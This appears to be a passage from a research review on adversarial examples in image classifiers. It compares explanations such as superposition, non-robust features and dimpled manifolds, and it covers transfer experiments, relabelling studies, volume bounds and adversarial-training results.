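This is the rule from the linear account, which moves the input along the difference between two weight vectors. Superposition explains the particular pattern of the change. The entry of δ for an input value of class c is proportional to v_c · (w_k − w_j), where v_c is the direction in which the encoder stores evidence for c. If all classes had perpendicular directions, this product would be zero for every class except j and k. When directions overlap, the best attack also changes the evidence for classes unrelated to the source or the target.

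Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions. Classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attack goes from class 1 to class 2. If class 3 lies halfway between them, at (1, 1)/√2, its entry is 0 and the attack does not change its inputs. If class 3 lies at (1, −1)/√2, its entry is −√2, while the entries for classes 1 and 2 are −1 and +1, so the attack changes the evidence for class 3 the most, even though class 3 is neither the source nor the target.

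To test whether real attacks match the formula, the researchers compared it with successful PGD perturbations. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. It was 0 for random directions.

This close match is expected in a linear network, where the gradient that PGD follows is itself a weighted sum of such differences. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability, because it also holds for perpendicular directions.

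In a control where every class had its own dimension, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tested. Each score depended only on the evidence for its own class, so changing the network's label required giving another class the most evidence, which also changed the true label. In another control, the researchers kept one class perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

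They also varied how crowded the layer was. The table shows how often the network still gave the correct label under attack.

| Size of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Crowding matters much more here than the number of classes, though adding classes could make errors more likely even without any overlap, because there are more wrong classes to choose from. The network with 10 classes in five dimensions was right 87.2% of the time, while the one with only 8 classes in two dimensions was right 11.1% of the time.

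### When attacks transfer between toy models

The formula for the best perturbation depends only on how the directions overlap, and rotating all the directions together doesn't change their overlaps. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, both networks therefore have the same best perturbation. An attack should then transfer between networks whose features are arranged in the same way.

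The arrangement depends in turn on the data. Features that often occur together would interfere often, so training tends to move them to directions where they disturb each other less. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data and tested attacks from one network on another:

- When the inputs were independent, nothing favoured one arrangement over another, and 5% of the attacks transferred.
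- When classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred.
- When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, almost every network learned the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

At least in this model, networks must store the features in the same arrangement, as well as learn the same features, for attacks to transfer between them. All the networks trained on independent inputs had learned to use the same evidence for the same classes, yet attacks on one hardly ever worked on another. This adds a condition to the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, in which attacks transfer because networks learn the same features.

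### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with a narrow layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the ten class scores. They attacked these networks by changing each pixel value by at most 2 levels out of 255. For each successful attack, they compared the predicted and measured effects on each class's score. The prediction was the overlap between the class's weight vector and the direction from the source class to the class the attack reached. The measured effect was how strongly the perturbation pushed the class's score up or down, according to the network's gradients. They left out the source and target classes, which would agree in any case, and calculated the correlation over the other eight.

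| Dimensions | Correlation | Average overlap between classes | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With two dimensions, the overlaps predicted the side effects of an attack very well. One attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the weight vectors. The network's low accuracy does not explain this, since a ResNet-50 with the same narrow layer reached 94.5% accuracy and still had a correlation of 0.80.

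However, the correlation of 0.89 is partly due to working in two dimensions, where an attack has few directions to choose from. If the class vectors are evenly spread, even a step in a direction chosen at random from those that favour the target over the source would give an average correlation of about 0.64.

With ten dimensions, the classes hardly overlap, so the overlaps can predict little and a correlation of 0.16 is unsurprising. But this network is no safer than the most crowded one, with 13.8% accuracy under attack compared with 11.5%. In the toy model, attacks stopped working once every class had its own dimension, but in the transformer they worked about as well as before. Stevinson and colleagues take the flat accuracy under attack as a sign that vulnerability isn't simply a result of low capacity. It also means that overlap between classes in the last layer can't be the main reason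 the wider transformer is easy to fool.

Ordinary networks often have even more dimensions per class. Without the narrow layer, the same transformer has 384 dimensions for ten classes, and ResNet-50 has 2,048 for ImageNet's thousand classes. ResNet-18 has only 512 for the same thousand. For networks with spare dimensions, the superposition account depends on features in earlier layers, which these correlations don't measure.

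Gorton and Lewis have some evidence about earlier layers. They counted the active features in a ResNet18 using sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations down into a few active features at a time. PGD attacks increased the count in every layer they examined, from 126 to 351 in the last one. This is consistent with an attack that uses many features at once. However, a single gradient step raised the count in that layer only to 128, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may be less reliable at breaking down the activations from attacked images.

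### What weight decay adds

A wide layer can still be crowded if the network uses only a few of its dimensions. To test this, Stevinson and colleagues removed the narrow layer and trained the transformer with increasing weight decay, which works much like L2 regularisation. They estimated how many dimensions the network used by counting the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) needed to capture 95% of the variation in its activations.

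With the lowest weight decay, the network used 29 of its 384 dimensions and the correlation was 0.14. With the highest, it used 6 and the correlation rose to 0.79. So networks can develop strong interference even when no layer is built to be narrow, and a layer's width doesn't reliably indicate how crowded it is. But at the lowest setting, which the researchers used for their other transformers, the network had almost three dimensions per class and very little interference. The interference became strong only when they increased weight decay at least sevenfold.

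Stevinson and colleagues suggest that regularisation may accidentally create vulnerabilities. In the networks that Melamed and colleagues analysed theoretically, L2 regularisation instead removed leftover weights that attackers could exploit. The transformer experiment doesn't show which effect is larger, because it measures the structure of the attacks and not how often they succeed.

### Crowding and the choice of target

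Stevinson and colleagues counted an attack on a transformer as successful if it produced any wrong label. They note that an attacker who wants a particular class may have to get past other classes that lie between the source and the target. In a crowded layer, this could make targeted attacks relatively harder.

Ten class vectors of equal length can be spaced evenly around a circle. If an image's activations lie at distance 1 from the centre, in the direction of its own class, the boundary with either neighbouring class is 0.31 away. To reach the class on the opposite side, the attacker has to move the activations to the centre, a distance of 1, because the regions of other classes lie in between, as on a flat map. If the ten classes instead have perpendicular directions in ten dimensions, all nine wrong classes are equally close, at 0.71. Crowding the classes into two dimensions therefore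 brings the nearest wrong class closer but moves the furthest one further away.

These distances are measured inside the network, not in the image. Still, they suggest that overlap between classes better explains why errors are easy to cause than why an attacker can reach almost any target class. A separate direction for each class would help more than overlap in reaching a chosen target. Overlap among the many features that feed into a class score could still help an attacker raise that score, as in the guacamole example, but nobody has yet measured this for every target class.

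### Sufficient, but not shown to be necessary

Introducing superposition is enough to make a toy model vulnerable, but neither Stevinson and colleagues nor Gorton and Lewis claim to show that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis have no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they can't tell how much of the network's vulnerability superposition causes. Their evidence from adversarially trained ResNet18s is indirect. Shi and colleagues also consider it an open question how common the mechanism is in deep networks.

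*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training can increase the number of features a network effectively uses while making the network more robust, especially when the task is simple and the network large. This is evidence against a simple link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability, because if superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should always reduce it. Stevinson and colleagues expect the role of superposition to vary in a similar way. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change, which may be interference in a network short of capacity and something else in a network with spare capacity.

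## First disagreement: does the change carry real information about the target class?

When an attack makes a network label a picture of a cat "guacamole", it may have added a faint pattern that distinguishes pictures of guacamole, or it may have exploited a quirk of that network's weights that has nothing to do with guacamole. The explanations disagree about which happens, and we can test them using a second network, trained separately.

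If the change only exploits geometry, it should not work on a second network. In the 2019 counting argument by Shamir and colleagues, the attacker solves equations that contain one network's weights, so the solution would not work on a network with other weights. The volume argument implies that every network has a guacamole region near the input, but it does not explain why the same step would reach that region in two networks. If steep gradients come from random starting weights, they would be almost perpendicular in two networks with different starting weights, so an attack on one would hardly affect the other.

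If the change carries features of the target class, other networks should respond to it and could even learn from it. The linear account is compatible with attacks that transfer to other networks and attacks that don't, because weights can come from the data or from chance. Superposition also allows both. In the toy models of Stevinson and colleagues, between 5% and 98% of attacks transferred, depending on whether the networks arranged their features alike. For the dimpled manifold model, Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main open problem, and hope that the shape of the manifold, which all networks share, will help solve it.

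### Training on the attacker's labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from the changes alone:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image and attack the image towards it, with an L2 change of at most 0.5. This is a root mean square change of about 2.3 brightness levels.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
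4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
5. Test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels. In one version, the researchers gave each image a random target. In the other, they gave each class a fixed target, the next class in the list, so every dog was labeled "frog" and every bird "cat". They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "insect". The table shows the accuracy on ordinary test images.

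| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10%. The new networks had learned to recognise real dogs from images labelled "dog" that mostly showed something else.

The fixed targets gave lower accuracy, but they are better evidence because they are the harder test. With random targets, dogs appear under every label equally often, so the network has little to learn from except the perturbations. With fixed targets, the visible content predicts the label perfectly. A network could fit the whole training set by learning to label anything that looks like a dog "frog", and it would then get almost every ordinary image wrong. To reach 43.7% accuracy, the network must often have relied on the perturbations even though it could have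 used the visible content.

Ilyas and colleagues also found that the new network followed the visible rule, calling an ordinary dog a "frog", for 16.2% of the test images. When they built the fixed-target set with an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed, with 5.8% of the new network's answers correct and 65.5% following the visible rule. Changes of this size rarely alter the label an adversarially trained network gives, so they contained little for the new network to learn.

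Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a weakness in the random-target version. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature averages zero under both labels before the attack. Afterwards it averages +0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for images labelled "dog", and a network can learn from this small difference. With fixed targets, the images labelled "cat" are dogs with a value of −0.9, so the feature still has the opposite sign from the one it has for real cats.

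To measure the effect, Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It labelled 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly after training on the random-target set, but only 6.81% after training on the fixed-target set, which is worse than guessing. Robust features may therefore explain a good part of the 63.3%, but Goh found no sign that they contributed to the 43.7%.

### What would happen if the pattern were useless

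In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published Goh's comment in a discussion of the experiment, along with the original researchers' reply to each comment. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues describe two possible worlds. In the first, adversarial examples come from bugs, such as a large weight on a pattern that carries no information about ordinary images. In the second, they come from patterns that help to classify ordinary images. A network trained on the attacked images could do well on ordinary ones only in the second world.

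The earlier invented example, with images of two numbers, shows why. Both numbers predict the class equally well, but the second number's values are ten times smaller, so the best classifier gives them weights of 4 and 40. If we attack every image with a change of length 0.3 and swap the labels, the best linear classifier for the altered images has weights of about −3.9 and 79. It uses the first number backwards and the second correctly, and it gets 82% of the ordinary images right.

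Suppose instead that the second number averages zero in both classes, and that the first classifier gave it a weight of 40 by mistake. The same attack still works, but the new classifier, with weights of about −3.9 and 119, classifies only 27% of ordinary images correctly. It has learned to rely on the second number, which is informative only in attacked images, and its negative weight on the first number, which is always informative, pushes it toward the wrong class.

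Theory has confirmed that such learning is possible in simple cases. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that with two normally distributed classes, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even when an arbitrarily strong attacker has altered the training data so much that nearly all the labels are wrong. Similarly, accuracy in the two-number example rises from 82% towards 98% as the attack grows. According to the paper, the result does not carry over to CIFAR-10, so it can't explain the 43.7%. For certain ReLU networks, *Feature Purification* (2020) gives what it describes as the first theoretical result on why attacks transfer between independently trained networks.

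### Other readings of the experiment

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the perturbations are not needed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, used it to label all 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, wrongly labelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, Wallace used a network trained on MNIST digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels recognised 91% of real digits.

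Wallace interprets both results as distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. On this view, the labels reveal how the first network works, and the attacked images are just another set of labelled errors.

Engstrom and colleagues largely accept this, but point out that the new network can have a different design, so it cannot be copying weights and must be learning features. A half-trained network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network can learn a useful association from that mistake. Wallace's result shows that learning from wrong labels does not prove that invisible features exist, since the useful cue may be visible. But in the fixed-target set, the visible cues point to the wrong answer, so the useful information must come from the perturbations.

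Shamir and colleagues explain the experiment without appealing to features. In their picture, all the images lie on a horizontal sheet, say at height 0.50, and the first network's boundary passes beneath the cats at 0.45 and above the guacamole at 0.55. The attack moves the cats down to 0.40, where they are labeled "guacamole", and the guacamole up to 0.60, where it is labeled "cat". The second network, trained from scratch, fits its boundary closely around these shifted images. If it passes 0.05 above the lowered cats and 0.05 below the raised guacamole, it lies at 0.45 and 0.55, where the first boundary was. Ordinary cats at 0.50 are therefore on the correct side.

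On this reading, "up means cat" is a convention of the first network that the second network learns from the altered images. Height carries no information about real cats, because all real images lie at 0.50. The explanation depends on how closely the second boundary follows the images. A flat boundary at 0.50 would also separate the altered images, but all real images would then lie exactly on it. Shamir and colleagues present the argument for two classes only. They regard it as compatible with the feature view, and associate the directions off the manifold with non-robust features.

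Superposition suggests that the change carries some real information about the target class, but that part of its effect comes from how the particular network stores its features. In the invented layer with 401 features, the shortest attack gets half its effect from raising the guacamole feature itself and half from that feature's overlaps with the other 400. A network that stores guacamole with different overlaps would respond to the first half but not the second. If real attacks are similar, another network could learn something from them, though less than the strength of the attack suggests.

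### Attacks that teach other networks nothing

The sharpest challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran searched for targeted perturbations that made one ResNet-18 give the chosen label while ten others, trained from different starting weights, still gave the correct one. Nakkiran then tested these perturbations on a newly trained network not used in the search, and repeated the fixed-target experiment with them. In the table, the "visible rule" is again the shifted labelling, in which a dog is labelled "frog".

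| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success on the attacked network | Same label on a new network | After training on the altered images: correct | After training: follows the visible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

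Nakkiran's perturbations moved inputs into the chosen class almost every time, but they did not fool other networks, and networks trained on them learned nothing useful. A targeted attack can therefore succeed without carrying any information about the target class that another network can use. Nakkiran concluded that ordinary PGD finds features, but that bugs are also abundant.

The changes may still contain features, though. The search rewarded changes that made the other ten networks more certain of the correct class, so it may have added faint features of the source class that hide those of the target. Even then, the change would contain something that only the attacked network responds to. The changes were also larger than those of Ilyas and colleagues, with an L2 limit of 2.5 instead of 0.5, or about 11.5 brightness levels instead of 2.3.

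Nakkiran also built a problem that has no fragile features to learn. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer for almost every test image, though it had still been robust after one epoch. So overfitting to wrong labels can create the vulnerability by itself, at least with two classes.

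Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to rule out bugs. They claimed that useful fragile features exist, so fixing every bug would not make networks robust. They also used Nakkiran's result against Wallace. Nakkiran's altered images have the first network's labels, just as ordinary attacked images do, so if any set of such labels were enough to copy a network, training a second network on these images should have copied the first. The same objection applies to the dimpled manifold reading, because Nakkiran's perturbations also move images across the first network's boundary, but the second network does not end up with a similar boundary.

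Networks that learn more from perturbed images also seem to be the ones to which attacks transfer more often. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on their fixed-target images, and attacks on the original ResNet-50 transferred most often to the designs that had learned most. This held for targeted attacks as well. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they don't transfer and networks don't learn from them. Five designs are a small sample, though, and a design that resembles a ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for other reasons.

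### Image directions that belong to a class

A year before the relabelling experiment, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*. To find the directions in input space that matter to each class, they moved images of other classes to that class's boundary and measured how the boundary curved there. On average over many images, the boundary curved strongly in a few directions and was almost flat in most.

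Moving an image along one of the curved directions had a predictable effect on the class score. On CIFAR-10, one direction for "frog" looked like a pattern of stray gashes. Adding or subtracting enough of this pattern changed the label of a bird picture to "frog". The curve of the score had almost the same shape for most images, only shifted up or down. The network therefore responds to the pattern largely regardless of the rest of the picture, which would explain why one perturbation can push many different images into the same class.

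Jetley and colleagues then kept only the images' components along selected directions. A relatively small number of the most curved directions was often enough for the networks to classify most test images as well as before, while the flattest directions were of little use. Perturbations from several standard attacks also lay mainly along the directions useful for classification, and an attack confined to the less useful ones needed a larger change.

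This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary attacks exploit directions irrelevant to the task. It also suggests how an attacker can pick a target, since each class has its own directions. But these experiments only show which directions a given network uses, not whether another network uses them too. They also don't conflict with Nakkiran's result, because standard attacks search for the most effective directions and aren't designed to avoid the useful ones.

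### Why a chosen label transfers less often than an error

Even if an attack carries features of the target class, the target label usually transfers to a second network much less often than misclassification in general, because the target class has to outscore every other class on that network too.

Suppose the second network scores a picture 5 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for guacamole. The perturbation pushed guacamole far ahead on the first network, but only part of its effect carries over. On the second network, cat falls to 2, guacamole rises to 3 and dog stays at 4, so the network classifies the picture as a dog. The attack has caused an error and tripled the guacamole score, but it has not produced the target class.

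*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* compares several generations of transfer methods on the task of making ImageNet networks classify images as "hen" while changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels. The table gives averages over seven families of networks. The attackers computed the first four kinds of perturbation using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the last using CLIP.

| Method | Year | "Hen" has the highest score | "Hen" is among the top five |
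|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2021 | 5.3% | 18.0% |
| SU | 2023 | 6.7% | 25.4% |
| FFT | 2024 | 16.5% | 33.2% |
| C-GNC | 2024 | 28.5% | 56.9% |
| UnivIntruder | 2025 | 30.4% | 68.0% |

Even the early rates are far above the 0.1% expected by chance with a thousand classes. The gap between the last two columns is consistent with partial transfer. It was widest on Swin, a family of vision transformers, where UnivIntruder put "hen" among the top five predictions for 95.9% of images but in first place for only 12.7%. Information about the target clearly reached these networks, but another class usually still ranked higher.

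Targeted attacks also transfer better between similar networks. C-GNC, which relied on a ResNet-50, succeeded on 50.7% of images against DenseNets, which are also convolutional, but on 3.7% against ordinary vision transformers. Ordinary targeted attacks transferred 52% to 82% of the time in Nakkiran's tests, where both networks were ResNet-18s and there were only ten classes.

In 2026, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attacks on chatbots reached much higher success rates, up to 93% without prior queries. But the figures are not directly comparable, because a chatbot describes the picture in words rather than choosing among 1,000 fixed classes.

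### One perturbation for many images and networks

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* introduces UnivIntruder, which produces a single perturbation for each target class and adds it unchanged to every image. Fort's multi-attacks also used one perturbation for many images, but fitted it to those particular images and one network. UnivIntruder makes its perturbation for "hen" using CLIP, the word "hen", the names of the other classes, and a collection of photographs with no ImageNet classes in it. It does this without using the attacked networks or their training images.

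Limited to 32 levels, these perturbations produced the chosen label for an average of 67% of images across 23 ImageNet networks and about 95% across the CIFAR-100 networks. A quirk of CLIP's weights is very unlikely to explain this. The perturbation must contain something that many networks, trained on different data, use as evidence for a hen.

How well this works depends on the target. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-100, again with a limit of 32 levels.

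| Target class | ResNet | VGG | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 95.3% | 90.9% | 97.4% |
| Tiger | 87.0% | 80.5% | 95.2% |
| Motorcycle | 82.4% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Cup | 65.3% | 75.8% | 97.9% |
| Road | 14.6% | 26.5% | 93.1% |

The same perturbation moved 93.1% of images to "road" on the vision transformers (last column), but only 14.6% on the ResNets. It evidently contains what those transformers use to recognise roads, while the ResNets use something else. The version of CLIP used in the attack is also a vision transformer, and the attacked transformers had been pretrained on other data before they learned CIFAR-100. Either fact could explain why they share more features with CLIP than the ResNets do. Whether a perturbation carries information about a class therefore depends partly on which network receives it.

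On ImageNet, "Labrador retriever" was the hardest of five targets. It was the top prediction for an average of 23.0% of images, compared with 64% to 70% for the other four targets, but was among the top five predictions for 63.4%. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog classes, so a perturbation that makes a picture look like a dog to the network may also raise the scores of many other dog classes.

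These perturbations are much larger than the smallest ones that work when the attacker has full access to a network. Ten volunteers saw no perturbation in 64.5% of the images at 16 levels, but could mostly see the perturbations at 32. Some of the information about the target class may be recognisable. When the researchers gave GPT-4o photographs altered by up to 16 levels, it named the hen, alone or together with the real object, in 54% of cases. In another 24%, it mentioned both but described the hen as an unnatural layer over the picture.

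Carlini and Wagner, by contrast, reached random ImageNet targets with a root mean square change of about half a level. To fool unknown networks, an attacker has to use features that those networks share, which requires a larger change. When the attack only has to work on a single known network, the attacker can combine shared features with that network's quirks in whatever proportion makes the change smallest. Neither the relabelling experiment nor the transfer tests measure this proportion.

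Nakkiran's method could be adapted to measure how much shared features contribute. One would find the smallest change that reaches each target class, then the smallest that does so without other networks responding to it. If the second change were much larger, shared features would be a large part of why small changes are enough for targeted attacks. If the two were about the same size, the network's own quirks would be enough, and ordinary attacks would contain shared features only because gradient descent finds them first.

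## Second disagreement: is the ease forced by dimension, or can training remove it?

If targeted attacks are easy because images have so many dimensions, no method of training can make them hard. If they are easy because of what ordinary training leaves in the weights, a different method should help. Adversarial training is the obvious test. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected effect of adversarial training |
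|---|---|
| Number of classes | Few-pixel targeted attacks remain possible |
| Volume in many dimensions | Little change, because the theorems cover every classifier |
| Near-linearity | Attacks need larger changes if the gradients shrink |
| Dimpled manifold | The dimples deepen, so attacks need larger changes |
| Fragile features | The network relies on robust features instead |
| Superposition | Features interfere less with one another |

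The last four all predict some improvement, so an improvement alone wouldn't show which of them is right. It would, however, be evidence against the claim that every classifier is vulnerable.

### When a robust classifier can exist

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) start from the fact that people can usually still recognize what a photograph shows after a small change to it. This is hard to reconcile with theorems that seem to rule out robust classifiers, so they ask what images must be like for such a classifier to exist.

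They call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if an attacker who can move every image by a Euclidean distance ε causes errors on at most a share δ of the images. The inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 with n dimensions. Their first theorem states that if such a classifier exists, at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its images inside a set whose volume is at most

C · exp(−nε)

where C is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that class's label. If all K classes are equally common, the same holds for every class, with Kδ in place of δ and the largest region's volume in place of C. The proof has three steps:

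1. Take a class that the classifier handles robustly. Its safe images lie at least ε inside the region with that label.
2. Peel a layer of thickness ε off this region. All the safe images lie in what remains.
3. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about volumes, at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region remains, which is less than exp(−nε).

With ε = 0.01 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the remaining share is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The volume argument also relies on the fact that almost all of a high-dimensional region lies near its surface. In that argument, the images are vulnerable because they are assumed to be spread out. Pal and colleagues instead assume that the images are safe and conclude that they occupy very little space.

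A small volume is necessary but not sufficient, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small set, and then no classifier could tell them apart. The second theorem therefore also requires the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has a set that contains all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier makes errors on at most a share δ + γ of the images under attack. It assigns each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set, except where these enlarged sets overlap. The theorem doesn't show how to find this classifier by training.

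Pal and colleagues illustrate this with two classes on a high-dimensional sphere. Class 1 lies within a distance of 0.1 from one pole, with every distance up to 0.1 equally likely, and class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut at distance 0.1 separates them. An attacker who can move points by 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of class 1 and almost none of class 2 across the cut, however many dimensions the sphere has. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee that adversarial examples exist here, because it depends on the highest density of the class, and the density of class 1 grows without limit towards the pole.

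### How little space image classes fill

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real image classes are this concentrated. For each class, they found the principal components and drew the smallest box along these directions that contained all the images. They then calculated the rate

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

If λ stays constant, the volume shrinks exponentially with the number of values n. A box has no volume unless there are more images than dimensions, so the experiments used low resolutions and at least 30,000 images per class, created by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. The table gives the average rate for a class and the rate for each whole collection.

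| Collection | Class, 32 × 32 | Class, 96 × 96 | Whole collection, 32 × 32 | Whole collection, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

At a rate of 0.80, the sides of the box have a geometric mean length of 0.45, where the range from black to white is 1. At a rate of 2.91, the mean length is 0.05. For VegSeed, the volume falls faster than exponentially, from about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ at 32 × 32 to about 10⁻³⁴⁹⁰⁰ at 96 × 96.

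Part of the rise in λ may come from the method. There are about ten images per dimension at 32 × 32 but barely more than one at 96 × 96, and with so few images the narrowest sides of the box come out too short. If the images were independent and normally distributed, this error would account for about 0.4 of the 2.1 rise on VegSeed, by a rough calculation. It could be larger here because the 30,000 images come from only 300 photographs per class. However, the box is larger than the class itself because it must contain every image, and this pushes the rates down.

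Even with these errors, the classes easily meet the volume condition. Applied to the cube of possible images, the inequality in the proof requires a rate of only about 0.04 for a classifier to withstand a root mean square change of 2.5 brightness levels, provided the images are not too close to the edges of the cube. Separation is the harder condition, and the boxes don't measure it. Most of each class's rate is shared by the whole collection, so it mainly reflects how little of the cube is occupied by photographs of any kind. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider separation generally intractable to assess for real images. Their measurements are therefore consistent with a robust classifier existing, but don't show that one does.

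They do show that the volume bound is of no use for these images. If a class fits into a box of volume exp(−λn), its highest density is at least exp(λn). The bound on the probability that an image is misclassified or has an adversarial example within a mean squared error of γ then becomes

1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ))

This exceeds zero in a large image only if πγ is about as large as λ. The attacks in the study used a γ of around 0.0001 or less, so πγ was about 0.0003 or less, while the smallest average rate in the table is 0.80. At that rate, the bound guarantees nothing until the root mean square change reaches about 129 of the 255 brightness levels. At a rate of 2.91, the change must reach 245 levels, nearly the difference between black and white. The theorem on targeted attacks depends on the same density, so it fails in the same way.

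### Resolution still helps the attacker

The theorem guarantees nothing, but attacks in the same study became easier as resolution rose, even against adversarially trained models. The next table shows the size of the change at which 90% of untargeted attacks on Food-30 had succeeded, converted to root mean square brightness levels.

| Network | Ordinary, 64 × 64 | Adversarially trained, 64 × 64 | Ordinary, 400 × 400 | Adversarially trained, 400 × 400 |
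|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 4.5 | 0.33 | 1.9 |
| MobileNet | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| EfficientNet | 0.86 | 1.6 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| CLIP with a small classifier | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

For the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the mean squared error of a successful attack 23-fold at 64 × 64 and 33-fold at 400 × 400. In distance, these are factors of 4.8 and 5.7. The other three networks gained less, with mean squared error rising by factors of about 1.7 to 7.4. For those three, increasing the picture size from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 reduced robustness more than adversarial training improved it. For example, an adversarially trained MobileNet was easier to fool at 400 × 400 than an ordinary one at 64 × 64.

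Adversarial training helped even less on ResynthDB. An adversarially trained MobileNet withstood changes of about 2.2 levels at 64 × 64 but only 0.12 at 400 × 400, barely more than the ordinary version's 0.07. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution matters more when a task depends on weak cues. This fits the feature view, because if only faint traces reveal which generator made an image, a network can't ignore faint patterns and still identify the generator.

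These results don't show that dimension itself is responsible, because higher resolution also adds fine detail that a network can learn to use and an attacker can alter. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures by copying pixels, which adds no detail, strong adversarial training removed the effect of image size on vulnerability. On Food-30, where larger pictures do contain more detail, the effect remained. The two studies used different networks and training, but the comparison suggests that detail matters as well as dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in geometry, the images or the networks.

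### How robust the best networks are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, records how many test images a network still labels correctly under AutoAttack and any stronger attack known for that network. The table gives the best results for CIFAR-10 (as of April 2026) and CIFAR-100 when the change to each value is limited. The other two rows come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust networks from the leaderboard with ordinary ones.

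| Images | Limit on the change | Correct under attack | Correct on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels per value | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 of 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels per value | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels per value | 62.12% | 78.80% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy scores 0.0% under the attack used in the first row. An early adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%. The current leader, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images, well above the best result in Bunzel's survey.

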